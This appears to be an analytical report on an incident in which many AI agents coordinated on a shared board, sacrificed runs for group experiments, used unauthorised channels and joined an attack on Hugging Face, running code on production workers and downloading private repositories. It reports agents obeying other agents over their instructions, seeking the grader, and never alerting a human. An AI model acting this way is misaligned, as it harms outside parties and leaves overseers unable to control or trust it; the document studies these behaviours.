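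KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It added that the result would be valuable to many agents and that its earlier mistake had lowered the value of its own run. It concluded, "We'll honor."

Wijk and colleagues pieced ARVO36861B's message together from two fragments and aren't sure that they did so correctly. They also could not confirm that KAM1196A carried out the experiment, although the agent's reasoning suggests that it did.

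KAM1196A seems to have gone ahead partly because it had promised to. It counted "continuity", presumably with what it had said before, as a reason. Unlike the models that broke their assigned promises in Shi and colleagues' experiment, KAM1196A had made its own promise, and another agent was demanding that it follow through.

### An agent with a large budget left

EARLY[big] was an unusual recruit because it still had a very large budget. It recognized the cost in its reasoning: "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" ("Oracle" seems to be the board's word for the information such an experiment would produce.) Other agents urged it to go ahead, in a message that included "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

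If EARLY[big] was right that it was poisoned, it gave up almost nothing of its own, because it could not have passed however long it worked. But its large budget was still useful to the group, because an agent with plenty of time left can help with many other projects. The group would have lost less if an agent about to run out of budget had given up its run instead, which may be why recruiters usually looked for such an agent.

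Wijk and colleagues learned of this case late in their investigation and could not find out how the experiment went.

### An agent that declined

Agent 49903, which had first suggested these experiments, backed out of its own. Near the end of its run, it prepared a more ambitious version that would also have tested a new method of getting a pass. It then estimated that the group's existing method was more than 90% likely to be good enough. The new method would help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5%, while the risk to its own task was "maybe >20%". It removed its preparations minutes before submitting its answer.

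On these figures, an agent that valued every other agent's pass as highly as its own would have gone ahead if the new method, when it mattered, could bring the others more than four passes (0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4). With hundreds of agents on the board, that seems like a low threshold. So 49903 either cared more about its own task than about anyone else's or doubted that its experiment would help the others much. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, 49903 doesn't mention other agents, and they don't report anyone pressing it to continue.

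Cotra told Dwarkesh that the altruism "was not absolute". In Cotra's view, agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one, and several considered an experiment and decided against it.

### Habits from cooperative training

OpenAI trains its most advanced models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit of collaborating then spread to other channels. It reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents had improvised their own channels and training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

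This is good evidence about why the agents talked to each other, but weaker evidence about why any of them would give up its own score, since training that rewards each agent for its own results should discourage that. Dwarkesh suggested that the agents might have shared a reward at some earlier stage. Suppose five agents work side by side and each is rewarded for the group's total number of correct answers. If an agent with a 20% chance of a correct answer gives it up, its expected reward falls by 0.2. If this raises the other four agents' chances by more than 5 percentage points each, its expected reward rises overall, so training reinforces the sacrifice. The agent might then behave the same way in a test where agents share nothing. This is a conjecture, and the alignment lessons in OpenAI's report concern communication between agents and do not mention a shared reward.

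The best evidence that the agents had a general habit of helping is that some volunteered without being recruited. One of these volunteers reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that it would not see the result after its run ended but that setting up the experiment would be altruistic. Agents also shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own problem while urging others to work on shared ones, though agents did prefer projects that would also help themselves. By contrast, models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment withheld help even when they would have lost nothing by giving it.

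Helping others was a less common motive for joining the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help others or return a favour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the tags closely. Most agents seem to have expected the attack to help with their own tasks, so joining it was different from giving up a run.

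### Obedience to other agents

The agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility, and one researcher they spoke to pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. KAM1196A's first reason for agreeing was that it should obey. Other agents often waited when another agent told them to, and dropped plans that another agent had vetoed.

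If obedience was the main cause of the sacrifices, they should have become more common when somebody asked for them. Some evidence supports this. Interest in 49903's idea faded after the first day and returned when a coordinator began assigning the work, and both KAM1196A and EARLY[big] hesitated until other agents pressed them.

However, the earliest volunteers acted on a suggestion, not an order. The agents were also ignoring the rules that OpenAI had set for their tasks, so anyone who explains the sacrifices by obedience has to explain why the agents gave more weight to a message from an unknown agent than to their original instructions. When the time came to follow the order, KAM1196A stalled, and before giving in it wrote about fairness and the benefit to others.

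### Little left to lose

The simplest explanation is that the volunteers expected to fail anyway. This fits how recruiters chose them and matches EARLY[big]'s reasoning almost word for word. It also fits 49903's refusal, because 49903 was about to submit an answer that it thought might pass.

In an essay on the incident, Dwarkesh rejects this as a full account. He argues that KAM1196A's struggle over its remaining budget shows it believed it was giving something up. He also finds it troubling that agents which thought they were doomed would by default help the group instead of alerting a human. This second point exposes a gap in the explanation, because an agent with nothing to lose has no reason to refuse, but it has no selfish reason to agree either and could just as well have stopped working.

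To volunteer, an agent therefore needs some concern for the others, but it may be very slight. Let *c* be the chance of passing that the agent gives up, *B* the number of extra passes its experiment is expected to bring the others, and *w* the weight it puts on another agent's pass relative to its own. It volunteers if *wB* is greater than *c*. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of saving 200 agents, so *B* is 20. An agent with a 2% chance of passing will volunteer if *w* is more than 0.001, and even one with a 50% chance will volunteer if *w* is more than 0.025.

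The explanations can therefore all be partly true. Cooperative training could have given the agents some concern for each other, while their poor prospects made the sacrifice look small. Recruiters then told them, accurately or not, that hundreds would benefit and that they themselves would lose nothing, which raised the recruits' estimates of *B* and lowered their estimates of *c*. An agent that simply obeyed would behave in much the same way, because the recruiters mostly gave their orders to agents that had little to lose, so these cases do not distinguish obedience from weighing the sacrifice against the benefit to others.

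Dwarkesh also proposed that the agents cooperated because they were so alike. Most were copies of the same model with similar instructions, so they would tend to reach the same decisions. This could explain why so many joined in and why none informed on the rest. It explains sacrifice much less well, because an agent that has ended its own run gains nothing when its copies end theirs. None of the volunteers that Wijk and colleagues quote argued that the others would choose the same way.

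### How far to trust the evidence

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying, one at a time, an agent's prospects, the benefit to others and whether there was an order. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the main model. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either, because it had shut the model down after the incident.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. They say these AI readers were often unreliable and that they could check only part of the work. The AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so they may have made the reasoning look nobler, or the coordination more impressive, than it was. The AI readers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk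 and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident that they would have caught them.

They searched for the most relevant or interesting examples of each behaviour, which helps show what agents are capable of but doesn't reliably show how often agents do it. They don't report how many agents a recruiter approached or how many refused, so a reader who knows only the striking cases could easily overestimate the typical agent's willingness. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so some of the evidence about motives is paraphrased.

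### Persuasion instead of a rewrite

The agents changed much of the software around them, but Wijk and colleagues report nothing to suggest that any agent edited its own instructions or code to make its promise binding. KAM1196A could change its mind until the last moment, and it nearly did before a message from another agent led it to keep its promise.

Persuasion may have been enough because the promises did not have to last long. Many volunteers were near the end of their runs and could act soon after agreeing. An agent could not desert once an experiment had crashed it. Yudkowsky's fighters, by contrast, have to stay loyal throughout a war. KAM1196A wavered when it had to wait between promising and acting, and a binding commitment would have made a difference there.

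The agents invented one device that a system of commitments could use. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature proves who made a promise, but it doesn't show that the agent will keep it. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

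Conditional commitments were rare. In one case, an agent offered to run a process that would help another agent if the other did the same in return, and the other confirmed that its half was running. Most help was unconditional. By the reasoning in the earlier models, this should have invited free-riding, but the investigators saw none, which is perhaps the most surprising part of the case. This may be because nearly all the agents were copies of one model that was inclined to help. A group that included a few selfish agents from another developer might have fared worse.

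The agents that gave up their runs helped the group learn things that no member could have found out alone. But by July 13 the group still lacked what it wanted, a method its members trusted to satisfy the strict grader they imagined. That grader did not exist, so much of what they learned did not help them pass the test.

The group's aims were also bad for outsiders. Its effort to learn about the grader led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An outcome can be a Pareto improvement for a group's members and still harm outsiders, and Hugging Face had no say in what the agents agreed.

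The most useful agent for Hugging Face would have been one that let the group down by alerting a human to what the others were doing. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of doing this. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted a human.
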